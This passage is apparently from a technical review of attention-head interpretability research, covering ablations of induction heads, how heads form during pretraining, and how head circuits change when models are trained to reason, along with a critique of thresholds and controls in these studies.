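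Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, let models adapt to fixed patterns. Halfway through pretraining, they chose the quarter of heads whose patterns varied least between texts, fixed those patterns at their averages and continued training. Final perplexity was 0.77% higher than with ordinary attention in a model with 124 million parameters, and 0.51% higher in one with 1 billion.

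The smaller penalty in the larger model doesn't show that larger models depend less on adaptive patterns, because the larger model also trained on longer texts (8,000 tokens instead of 4,000), and longer texts reduced the penalty for the smaller model too. Training also continued after the replacement, so the experiment measures how well a model can learn to manage with some fixed patterns, which could differ greatly from how much it was using adaptive ones.

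Fixing randomly chosen heads, with the same number in each layer, nearly doubled the penalty compared with fixing the heads with the steadiest patterns. The steadiest heads were mostly in earlier layers and tended to spread their attention widely. For the same amount of training text, keeping these heads with fixed patterns gave lower perplexity than removing them. In a longer training run, removing heads with low scores on Michel and colleagues' gradient measure worked better than either. The heads that least need adaptive patterns are therefore not necessarily the best ones to remove.

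### Removing the five strongest induction heads

Induction heads offer a way to compare how much smaller and larger models depend on particular heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gave models a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model can't predict the first block, but it can predict the second by copying. The benefit from copying, which Wang calls the induction gain, is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second:

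$$G = \bar L_{\text{first}} - \bar L_{\text{second}}$$

For the smallest GPT-2, the losses were 12.61 and 0.21, a gain of 12.40. Wang then mean-ablated the five heads with the strongest induction patterns. The losses became 12.51 and 7.65, so the gain fell by 60.8% to 4.86.

Wang also removed a larger group of heads. Wang formed the groups using only the model's weights, by measuring how closely the directions in which each head writes match those that later heads read, and put strongly connected heads in the same group. The last two columns below describe the group that contained most or all of the five induction heads.

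| Model | Total heads | Five heads as a share | Gain lost without the five | Heads in the group | Gain lost without the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 3.5% | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 1.3% | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 3.5% | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 0.5% | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% |

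The table leaves out GPT-Neo-125M, where removing random heads was also very damaging.

The three GPT-2 models copied almost equally well before the ablation, with losses of 0.20 to 0.24 on the second block. The shared-floor objection therefore can't explain why the ablation impaired copying so much more in the smallest model. But the larger models weren't better at the task, so the comparison shows how dependence on five heads varies with size when copying ability is about the same.

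Wang attributes the small losses in the larger GPT-2 models to other heads compensating. This is plausible, since removing the rest of the group from GPT-2 medium while keeping the five induction heads eliminated 75.4% of the gain. But five heads are also a much smaller share of the heads in a larger model. Matching the share removed from the smallest GPT-2 would require removing about 13 heads from the medium model and 25 from the large one, and the losses might then be much closer.

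Pythia-2.8B has more heads than any of the other models, yet it lost 41.3% of its gain without its top five. A model with many heads can therefore still depend heavily on its strongest few.

Removing the groups shows that even the larger GPT-2 models depend heavily on some set of heads for copying. In GPT-2 medium, removing the group reduced the gain by 93.4%, compared with only 2.0% for removing 47 random heads. The result for GPT-2 large is less clear, because removing random sets of the same size as the group reduced the gain by 20% to 24%. Removing the group also did so much general damage that the second block became harder to predict than the first, which is why the reduction exceeds 100%.

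The smallest GPT-2 also has redundancy like that of heads A and B in the three-head model. Its group contained five induction heads, a previous-token head, and 24 other heads. Removing only the previous-token head reduced the gain by 1.9%, and removing only the 24 others reduced it by 13.5%. Removing those 25 heads together reduced it by 72.9%.

In another test, Wang deleted two directions from the residual stream at every layer. GPT-2 large lost 81.8% of its induction gain, compared with only 3.6% when its top five induction heads were removed. The heads may be able to replace one another because they communicate through the same few directions. But the deletion wasn't very selective. It also raised the model's loss on ordinary text by 1.3, while deleting random directions had almost no effect.

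### Models with the same depth but different training

Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared three models that reach a depth of 36 layers in different ways. The dense model had 36 separate layers from the start of training. The grown model started with four layers and repeatedly added a copy of its middle four until it had 36, and each copy trained separately once it was added. The looped model had 28 separate layers but ran a block of eight of them twice, so each pass also applied 36 layers. It had about 2.45 billion parameters, while the other two had about 3 billion each. All three trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order.

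The dense model depended least on induction heads, although its average score on nine multiple-choice benchmarks (61.3%) was between those of the grown model (62.9%) and the looped model (60.5%). Dependence on these heads therefore did not simply rise with general performance. Kapl and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they showed the induction pattern, set aside the top function-vector heads, and used mean ablation on up to 20% of all heads. When they ablated larger shares, performance on tasks with ten worked examples fell further in the grown and looped models than in the dense one.

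Before the ablation, the looped model did about as well as the dense model on these tasks, so it didn't fall further just because it started higher. The grown model did start higher, so a shared floor could explain part of its larger drop.

That objection also applies to their other main measure, which compares the average loss early and late in a text:

$$S = \bar L_{40\text{–}60} - \bar L_{490\text{–}510}$$

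The subscripts are token positions. A high score means that predictions improve a lot as the model sees more text. The grown and looped models had higher scores than the dense one before the ablation, and their scores fell more after it. A high score doesn't necessarily mean good predictions, though. A model whose loss falls from 3.4 to 2.9 scores 0.5, while one whose loss falls from 3.2 to 2.8 scores 0.4, although its predictions are better at both points. Similarly, the looped model had a higher score than the dense model but a higher loss throughout the text.

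Kapl and colleagues also measured how much the loss rose at each position when they removed 9% of the heads. Removing induction heads raised the loss more at later positions, especially in the grown and looped models. In those two models, it eventually raised the loss more than removing function-vector heads did, but in the dense model removing function-vector heads still had the larger effect. On the tasks with worked examples, removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads in all three models.

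These results suggest that how a model gets its depth can change which heads it depends on, whether or not the model is better overall. But Kapl and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so chance could explain some of the difference. In the grown model, many of the strongest induction heads are copies of the same early heads. Removing a large share of them may take out several copies at once, leaving fewer that could fill in.

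### Skipping whole attention layers

A model may also be able to do without attention in some of its layers. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) tested several language models with attention skipped in the top layers, keeping only the feed-forward networks. On three of four datasets, which covered capital cities, questions about a passage and news articles, some models still performed surprisingly well. On the fourth, which contained mathematical exercises, every model's performance fell to chance. The paper suggests that every token in such an exercise matters, so the model may need attention in all its layers.

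The choice of tasks can therefore make a stronger model seem more dependent on attention. Removing attention from the top layers greatly lowers the score of a strong model that can do the exercises, but doesn't lower the score of a weak model that was already guessing, even if the weak model uses attention heavily in those layers. A fair comparison would need tasks that both models can do well, such as Wang's copying test.

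## Which heads form as a model improves during pretraining?

Previous-token heads and induction heads form early in pretraining, typically within the first few billion tokens, and models get much better at using earlier text at about the same time. Ablations show that induction heads are responsible for much of this improvement in small models, but for large models the evidence from training is mainly that the heads form at about the same time as the improvement.

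Comparing checkpoints from a single training run is the cleanest way to study how heads form, because the architecture, random starting weights, training text and position of each head stay fixed. But a single run may be unusual, and the model improves at many things at once.

### Induction heads and the sudden gain from context

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured how much better each model predicts late in a text than early in it:

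$$S = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

The score is $L_{50} - L_{500}$, the average loss on the 50th token minus the average loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, the score rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

The benefit models got from context rose between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads because these rely on a head in an earlier layer, never gained much from context.

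The changes in individual predictions also look like copying. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the model got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had already appeared. But it got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

After the rise, the score was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one. The large models predicted better at every position but gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Induction heads may therefore help explain why a model improves at one point in its training, but the score is not evidence that they explain why large models outperform small ones. However, Olsson and colleagues point out that the same gain is probably harder to achieve from a lower starting loss, so larger models may be using additional mechanisms.

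The timing is also weaker evidence than 34 models might suggest. Models that shared a dataset read it in the same order, so something in the data could have affected them all at once. However, small models trained only on books went through the same change. The larger models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, which makes it harder to tell whether two changes coincided.

### Changing when induction heads can form

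To test whether the timing was a coincidence, Olsson and colleagues made induction heads easier to form. They blended each token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$\tilde k_j = \sigma k_j + (1-\sigma)k_{j-1}$$

Each head has its own $\sigma$, a number between 0 and 1 learned during training. A head can then find a token by what came before it, without help from an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed the gain from context that they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models developed it sooner.

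This is much better evidence than the original coincidence, because the improvement moved when the researchers changed how easily induction heads could form. But they tested this change only in models with one or two layers, and the blended keys could also help other heads that benefit from information about the previous token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) tracks 19 quantities in a toy model during training. Three of these became larger than the others, and together they form an induction head. When the researchers allowed only those three to change during training, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner than before. Changes in the other 16 therefore weren't necessary, at least for this simple task.

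### Removing induction heads

Olsson and colleagues also performed more than 50,000 ablations on their small models. They ran the model once to save every attention pattern, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and later heads using their saved patterns. This measures what a head contributes to later outputs but not its effect on where later heads attend. A previous-token head can therefore seem unimportant even when the induction heads could not work without it.

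From the start of the abrupt rise to the end of training, induction heads accounted for almost all the gain from context in small models without feed-forward networks. Removing most of the other heads increased the score, but as with Kapl and colleagues' similar measure, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better predictions.

The table shows how Olsson and colleagues assess their own evidence. The small models have one to six layers, and the full-scale ones have 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

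| Claim about the gain from context | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward networks | Full-scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They are less confident about small models with feed-forward networks because those networks can combine the outputs of several heads. Removing one head can then disrupt a later calculation in ways that don't reflect the head's normal role. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models because it would have taken too much computation. Kapl and colleagues later ablated heads in models with about 3 billion parameters, which provides some of the missing causal evidence, although function-vector heads mattered more in those models on tasks with worked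 examples.

In a replication published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns of individual heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. Removing a head raises the loss, and he measured how much of that increase the idealised pattern avoided. For a previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of it. For an induction head, a simple matching rule avoided about 65%, and matching pairs of tokens as well avoided another 10%, so induction describes most but not all of what such a head does in these models.

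### Heads that help distinguish word senses

*Start Making Sense(s)* also found weaker causal evidence in larger models. Rivière and Trott studied how Pythia models learn to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. For example, "lamb" means food in "She liked the marinated lamb" and an animal in "She liked the friendly lamb". People had rated how related the two meanings were for 504 pairs of sentences like these. For each pair, Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the model's vectors for the ambiguous word in the two sentences. They measured performance as $R^2$, the share of the variation in human ratings that these distances explain.

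At the end of training, $R^2$ was 0.15 for the 14-million-parameter model and 0.52 for the 410-million-parameter model, compared with 0.64 for agreement between people. Performance rose sharply at around steps 1,000 and 2,000, or after about 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens. By then the smaller model was close to its final score, but larger models kept improving.

To find heads that might be responsible, Rivière and Trott measured how much each head attended from the ambiguous noun to the word that clarified it. They looked for heads whose attention rose and fell with performance across checkpoints. In the 14M model, two heads in layer 3 stood out. One gave 0.76 of its attention to the clarifying word, but mostly because that word came immediately before the noun. In phrases such as "friendly sort of lamb", this head attended to "of", while the other still attended to "friendly".

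Six heads in the 410M model were chosen because they attended to the clarifying word in several kinds of sentence and their attention to it tended to increase as performance did. Changes in word order and part of speech affected these heads much less than the smaller model's heads. The larger model's heads therefore seem to have a more general function, though this comparison involves only one run of each size.

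Across the two models, changes in a head's attention accounted for as much as 77% of the variation in performance during training. In the 14M model, however, the logarithm of the training step alone accounted for about 85%. A quantity that changes quickly early in training and slowly later can match the performance curve even if it has nothing to do with word meanings.

The ablations are more informative. At each checkpoint, Rivière and Trott set the chosen heads' query and key matrices to zero, so that the heads' attention no longer depended on the words. They did the same to other heads in the same layer and compared the damage. In a second version, instead of zeroing the matrices, they reset them to their values from the first step of training.

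On average over training, disabling the chosen heads in the 14M model's best layer lowered $R^2$ by 0.03 more than disabling the control heads, and restoring the early matrices lowered it by 0.05 more than in the controls. These effects are large for a model whose final score is 0.15. In the 410M model, both interventions lowered $R^2$ by only about 0.001 more than the controls when averaged over layers, and neither had a reliable extra effect in the best-performing layer.

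The difference between the chosen and control heads first appeared around step 1,000 in both models, which supports the link between these heads and the early improvement. The effect may be so small in the 410M model because it has 384 heads, compared with 24 in the 14M model, so other heads can more easily compensate. The selection method could also be responsible. Rivière and Trott acknowledge that heads chosen for working across many kinds of sentence may not matter most for the test sentences.

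They repeated the search for heads on nine runs of the 14M model, but did not repeat the ablations. In every run, the largest changes in attention came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The strongest head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the others.

This closely resembles what Trott found for previous-token heads, and the repeated runs may partly be measuring those same heads. The clarifying word always comes immediately before the noun in the test sentences, so a previous-token head would score highly even if it had nothing to do with word meanings. The nine runs show that the timing is reproducible, but the evidence that these heads improve performance comes from one run of each model.

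### Heads can change roles during training

The function of a head at a given position can change during training. In the 14M model, disabling one of the two chosen heads did more damage early in training, and disabling the other did more damage later. Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton".

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found a similar shift between layers in a small model trained to choose the correct label from its context. The model first learned to guess between the two labels it had been shown, then suddenly reached 99.99% accuracy as its induction heads formed. Earlier in training, the first layer's heads had directly improved predictions, but cutting their direct route to the output in the finished model reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

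Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, tracked these changes with a measure of complexity. (This is not the Wang who removed groups of induction heads.) The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains a model's weights near their current values, and is lower when the weights can vary in more ways without changing the loss. The refined version varies only the weights of one head:

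$$\lambda = -\lim_{t \to 0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

$V(t)$ is the volume of nearby settings of those weights that change the loss by less than $t$. Suppose a head had only one weight, $w$, with a best value of 0. If the loss rises as $w^2$, halving $t$ divides the permitted range of $w$ by $\sqrt{2}$, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the loss rises as $w^4$, which is flatter near 0, $\lambda$ is 0.25. For real heads, the researchers estimate $\lambda$ from the average rise in loss when they randomly perturb the weights.

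They applied this to a two-layer model without feed-forward networks. The heads' coefficients followed similar curves at first, then separated. An algorithm sorted the heads by the shape of their curves, and its groups matched the researchers' own grouping by function: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and heads that predict common sequences of several tokens. Previous-token heads developed before induction heads, as expected if induction heads rely on them. At step 8,500, some heads that ended up in the first three groups were helping to predict simple common sequences.

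The two induction heads had nearly the same coefficient on general text at the end of training, but one had a much higher coefficient on code. Ablations supported this difference, since removing that head harmed predictions most in passages with more punctuation and special characters.

The coefficient doesn't measure a head's importance. In the second layer, induction heads had lower coefficients than heads that memorised many common sequences, because copying is a simpler rule. Wang and colleagues also caution that their estimate assumes training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely partway through. They trust the ranking of the heads more than the exact values.

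### Attention entropy during OLMo's training

Attention may also become more concentrated as models improve. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Head Entropy of LLMs Predicts Answer Correctness*, followed the entropy of each head through the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. They plotted it alongside the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Their version of entropy is

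$$H = -\ln\sum_j \alpha_j^2$$

For the weights 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24 from the earlier example, this gives 0.66, compared with 0.83 for ordinary entropy. Both versions have the same maximum.

The researchers expected entropy to fall during training because spread-out patterns are easier to change. A small increase in a token's score raises its weight $\alpha_j$ at a rate of $\alpha_j(1-\alpha_j)$. These rates add to $1-\sum_j\alpha_j^2$ over a row, which is 0.49 for the example but only 0.04 for the weights 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The researchers report that entropy did fall over OLMo's training.

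However, a pattern that is easy to change could become either more or less concentrated. Ostmeier and colleagues offer their argument as motivation, not a guarantee, and acknowledge that the size of a real update also depends on the gradient reaching the head, which they did not measure. Growing attention sinks would also lower entropy, and in Gu and colleagues' experiment with weight decay, sinks became much more common while predictions got slightly worse.

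Ostmeier and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect answers from the same finished model, so differences in training time can't explain the results. Average entropy, with no further training to interpret it, had an AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five datasets. This means a randomly chosen correct answer would have lower entropy than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 74% of the time. Entropy is therefore a useful warning sign, but harder questions could both spread out a model's attention and cause more mistakes. Ostmeier and colleagues did not alter any head's entropy to test whether accuracy would change.

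### From timing to cause

So many things change together early in training that they all correlate, and timing alone cannot identify a cause. Pythia's previous-token heads form after about 2 billion tokens, and its ability to distinguish word senses improves sharply at about 2 and 4 billion. Over the same period, the 14M model learns to rank "wooden beam" above "beam wooden". Olsson and colleagues suggest that a model might learn at this stage to combine heads across layers, which would make both induction heads and other useful mechanisms possible.

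Ablating a head at a checkpoint tests whether the model uses that head at that point in training. It doesn't show that the model would have failed to improve without the head, because other heads might have learned the same function. To test that, researchers have to change training, such as by making a type of head easier or harder to form.

| Study | Models | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | One to six layers | Removed heads at successive checkpoints; changed the keys during training in one- and two-layer models |
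| Olsson and colleagues | 13 million to 13 billion parameters | None |
| *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* | Toy model | Trained only the parts that form an induction head |
| *What needs to go right for an induction head?* | Small model | Cut the first layer's direct route to the output at successive checkpoints |
| *Start Making Sense(s)* | One run each of Pythia 14M and 410M | Disabled heads' queries and keys at each checkpoint |
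| *Start Making Sense(s)* | Nine further runs of Pythia 14M | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Two-layer model | Removed heads to check what they do |
| Ostmeier and colleagues | OLMo 2 1B | None |

Only two of these studies changed training to test whether induction heads cause the improvement, and both used very small models. In models with billions of parameters, other mechanisms that form at the same time could account for more of the gain than induction heads do.

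## How do the heads change when a model is trained to reason?

Training a model to reason changes which attention heads score highest on attribution measures, but there is little evidence that it creates new "reasoning heads". It seems more likely that the model uses its existing heads differently. A reasoning model writes out a long series of steps before it answers, and it usually learns to do this in post-training. Post-training changes a model's weights but doesn't add heads, so a "new" head can only be one that did little before post-training and does more afterwards.

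### How Park and colleagues find emergent heads

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, argue that post-training does produce new heads. They compared Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models, with versions trained to reason. They trained some of these versions themselves. The AI company DeepSeek trained the others by distillation, teaching them to imitate reasoning written by its larger R1 model.

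Their method treats a model as a network in which the output of each head or feed-forward block feeds into later ones. It gives a score to every connection, or edge, using a refinement of attribution patching. The ordinary version takes a gradient at a single point. This one averages gradients along a straight path from a corrupted prompt to a clean one:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u - z'_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v\,\mathcal{L}\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\right)$$

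Here $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of component $u$ on the clean and corrupted prompts, and $z$ and $z'$ are the token vectors of the whole prompts. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's predictions are from those on the clean prompt, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the input of component $v$. Park and colleagues used 100 steps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same method because it can score all components at once.

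Averaging helps when a head's effect is nonlinear. In the three-head model with the squared term, the true effect of head C is 0.5. Ordinary attribution patching gave 0 or 1.0, while averaging over 100 steps gives 0.495.

Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 edges with the highest scores, removed those below a threshold of 0.1, and called the rest a circuit. A head counts as emergent if it appears in the post-trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

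### Many lasting heads or a few changing ones

For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the base circuit had 56 heads on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each kind of training added some:

| Training | Emergent heads |
|---|---|
| Distillation by DeepSeek | 32 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 220,000 worked solutions | 34 |
| Reinforcement learning on the same dataset | 19 |
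| Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems | 20 |

About two-thirds of the base circuit's heads stayed in the distilled model's circuit, so the emergent heads made up nearly half of it.

The reinforcement learning method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has the model write several answers to each question and compares their rewards:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

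If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a score of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely.

Park and colleagues built a new circuit every 100 training steps. During supervised fine-tuning, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, and most stayed until the end. During reinforcement learning, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones seemed to rise and fall with the reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, rewards whole answers, and the resulting gradients can change many weights at once. It has no step that tests or prunes individual heads, although Park and colleagues describe these changes as a search that tries out heads and drops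 those that don't improve the reward.

Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate 40 times that of reinforcement learning on the same dataset, so it changed the weights more at each step. This alone could explain why more heads crossed the threshold. However, reinforcement learning added many heads to the circuit of Llama 3.2 1B after step 500, despite an even lower learning rate. Park and colleagues suggest that this model started with weaker mathematical skills. How many heads training adds may therefore depend on the starting model as well as the training method.

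Park and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning also made the model worse overall, causing more new mistakes than it fixed, often because the model overcomplicated problems that it used to solve. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K added fewer emergent heads but raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 56 to about 67 within 200 steps, though later checkpoints lost part of the gain. The number of emergent heads is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has improved.

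### The threshold problem

The threshold causes the same trouble as the cutoff for the sink rate: a head whose score moves from just below it to just above it counts as new, even if it has hardly changed. In this invented example, the numbers are the scores of each head's strongest edge:

| Head | Before training | After training | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.099 | 0.101 | Emergent |
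| Q | 0.110 | 0.500 | Already present |
| R | 0.101 | 0.099 | Lost |

Q changes far more than P, but only P counts as emergent. The limit of 5,000 edges can also mislead, because an edge can enter the circuit when a competing edge becomes weaker. So can judging a head by individual edges, since a head with ten edges of 0.09 would be left out while one with a single edge of 0.11 would be included.

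Park and colleagues also calculated a graded measure of change:

$$E = \frac{I_{\text{post}} - I_{\text{pre}}}{I_{\text{post}} + I_{\text{pre}} + \varepsilon}$$

$I$ is a head's share of the total edge scores, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. This doesn't solve the problem, because $I$ includes only the edges already in the circuit. P's importance before training is therefore 0, and its $E$ is almost 1, the highest possible value. If Q's share rises in proportion to its edge score, its $E$ is only 0.64. With all the edges included, P's $E$ would be about 0.01.

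The threshold might also explain some of the changes during reinforcement learning, because small updates could move heads back and forth across it without changing what they do. Building several circuits for one unchanged model, each from a different sample of problems, would show how many heads enter or leave the circuit by chance.

The prompts may also explain some of the apparent change. For the base model, the clean prompt contained the start of one of its own answers, such as "To determine the molecular", and the corrupted prompt contained the start of a reasoning model's answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". For the reasoning model, Park and colleagues swapped the two. The circuits may therefore partly reflect heads that respond to writing style. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that suitable pairs of prompts are much harder to construct for multi-step behaviour than for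 tasks that fit a template.

Park and colleagues' results show that the prompt alone can change which heads are in a model's circuit. Qwen3-8B has the same weights whether the prompt turns explicit reasoning on or off. Its circuit had many more heads with reasoning off, and they found no heads specific to having it on. Running the base and post-trained models on identical prompts would separate the effect of training from the effect of the text.

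### Removing the emergent heads

Park and colleagues tested whether the emergent heads matter by zero-ablating about 5 to 10 heads at a time in the distilled models. They compared emergent heads, heads found only in the base model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA. AMC is another mathematics competition, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

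| Distilled model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B | Emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B | Base only | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B | Emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B | Base only | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
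| 7B | TriviaQA | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Removing the emergent heads lowered all four of the 1.5B model's scores, which Park and colleagues take as evidence that these heads matter for reasoning. But each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the fall from 30.0 to 26.6 is equivalent to one problem, and the fall on the 2025 test is equivalent to three. Removing the base-only heads lowered the GPQA and AMC scores more than removing the emergent heads did. The GPQA result is especially hard to interpret because guessing among its four options would score 25%, which is higher than the model's score with no heads removed.

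In the 7B model, removing the emergent heads improved three of the four scores. It raised the AIME 2024 score by the equivalent of four problems. Removing the base-only heads raised it by the same amount, so the result is hardly evidence that the emergent heads were hurting the model's performance.

It isn't clear how much of this is chance. If a model had a 40% chance of solving each of 30 problems and answered each one once, its score would typically vary by about 9 points from run to run. The variation would be smaller if it always solved some problems and never solved others. Park and colleagues averaged their scores over several answers to each problem, which would reduce the variation to about 4.5 points with four answers, the fewest they mention. But they give no error bars and don't say how many answers they used for each of these ablations.

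They also didn't remove randomly chosen heads, so it isn't clear how much damage removing any 5 to 10 heads would do. The 1.5B model collapsed without its TriviaQA heads, which shows that losing a few heads can ruin its mathematics even when they weren't selected for reasoning. Mean ablation didn't separate emergent heads from base heads either. In a small trial on AMC, removing five of either kind from the 1.5B distilled model lowered its score from about 60 to about 50.

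In Qwen3-8B, Park and colleagues removed some of the heads found only when reasoning was off. With reasoning still off, four of the five benchmark scores rose and AMC fell. The researchers suggest that some of these heads are redundant and interfere. But the score on each AIME paper rose by the equivalent of only two problems, and when the model could make up to 64 attempts at each problem, the intact version still did slightly better.

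### Receiver heads

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) looked instead for changes in attention patterns. They studied a distilled reasoning model with 14 billion parameters and 1,920 heads, using 20 solutions to 10 mathematics problems. The solutions averaged about 144 sentences. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated their attention on a few earlier sentences.

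To find these heads, they averaged attention over all the tokens in each pair of sentences. They then calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones at least four sentences away, and measured how uneven the results were with kurtosis:

$$K = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2\right)^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the attention that sentence $i$ receives, and $\bar x$ is the average over all $n$ sentences. The kurtosis is 8.1 if nine sentences receive 0.01 and one receives 0.11, but 1 if five receive 0.01 and five receive 0.03. Kurtosis doesn't measure how large the differences are, so nine sentences at 0.019 and one at 0.029 also give 8.1, even though they all receive fairly similar attention.

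The classification was reasonably consistent, with a correlation of 0.67 between the heads' scores on two halves of the problems. The sentences that received the most attention usually stated a plan, expressed doubt or checked earlier work. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) has since used receiver heads to identify influential sentences in a reasoning model's output. However, the connection with influence is fairly weak. When Bogdan and colleagues replaced sentences and had the model continue from there, the resulting changes in later sentences had an average correlation of 0.22 with receiver-head attention. They also warn that a sentence's position affects how much attention it receives.

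To compare the reasoning model with a base model, Bogdan and colleagues gave Qwen 14B the text that the reasoning model had written and found the base model's receiver heads separately. The reasoning model's top 16 heads gave the most attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention as the base model's did. Using the same text for both models avoids the problem with Park and colleagues' prompts, although the text might still have been less familiar to the base model. More importantly, Bogdan and colleagues found no such difference between an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its distilled version, and they call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

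They removed receiver heads from the 14B reasoning model and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of other heads in the same layers, a control that Park and colleagues' ablation lacks. The model attempted 32 problems 16 times each and got 64.1% right with all its heads.

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
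| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 receiver heads or 128 control heads made no significant difference to accuracy. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy significantly more than removing 512 control heads. But removing the control heads still lowered it by 27 points, about three-quarters of the drop from removing receiver heads, so the effect of removing receiver heads is not all specific to them.

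In some late layers, most heads were receiver heads, so the control group had to include a few of them. This may have understated the gap. The result is decent evidence that receiver heads matter somewhat more than others in this reasoning model. It doesn't show that training made them more important, because Bogdan and colleagues didn't repeat the ablation in the base model.

### Important heads in base models

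Base models already have heads that matter much more than others for multi-step arithmetic. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, found them in Llama 3.1 8B and in three sizes of Qwen3, all before post-training. (This team is separate from Zhang and Wang, who tested attribution patching.)

They recorded the length of each head's output vector at every step as a model answered 10 questions from GSM8K. For each pair of heads, they estimated how much information the two lengths at one step give about the two lengths at the next. They then separated the information that either head provides on its own from the information that requires both. Suppose one head provides 0.3 bits, the other provides 0.2, and together they provide 0.6. The method counts the smaller amount, 0.2, as shared. Another 0.1 comes only from the first head, and the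 remaining 0.3 requires both.

The full method applies this division to both steps. A head's composition score measures the information that requires both heads in a pair at both steps, averaged over all the head's pairings. Its preservation score does the same for information that the two heads share. Composition-oriented heads have a high composition score relative to their preservation score. They tended to be in the interior layers, although the exact location varied between models. These labels describe how the lengths of the outputs vary over time, so they don't directly show that a head combines ideas or steps in an argument.

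Zhang and colleagues then removed heads cumulatively in three different orders and measured accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy generally fell fastest when they removed the most composition-oriented heads first, more slowly when they removed heads at random, and slowest when they removed the most preservation-oriented heads first. They found the same ranking in Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned model.

The random order is a useful control, but it didn't draw heads from the same layers as the composition-oriented heads. Removing any heads from the middle of a model might do more damage than removing heads spread across its layers. Zhang and colleagues did exclude the first and last layers, which helps a little. A control like Bogdan and colleagues' would show whether composition-oriented heads matter more than their neighbours. Testing on a task that requires little reasoning would also show whether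 the effect is specific to reasoning.

### New heads or existing heads used differently?

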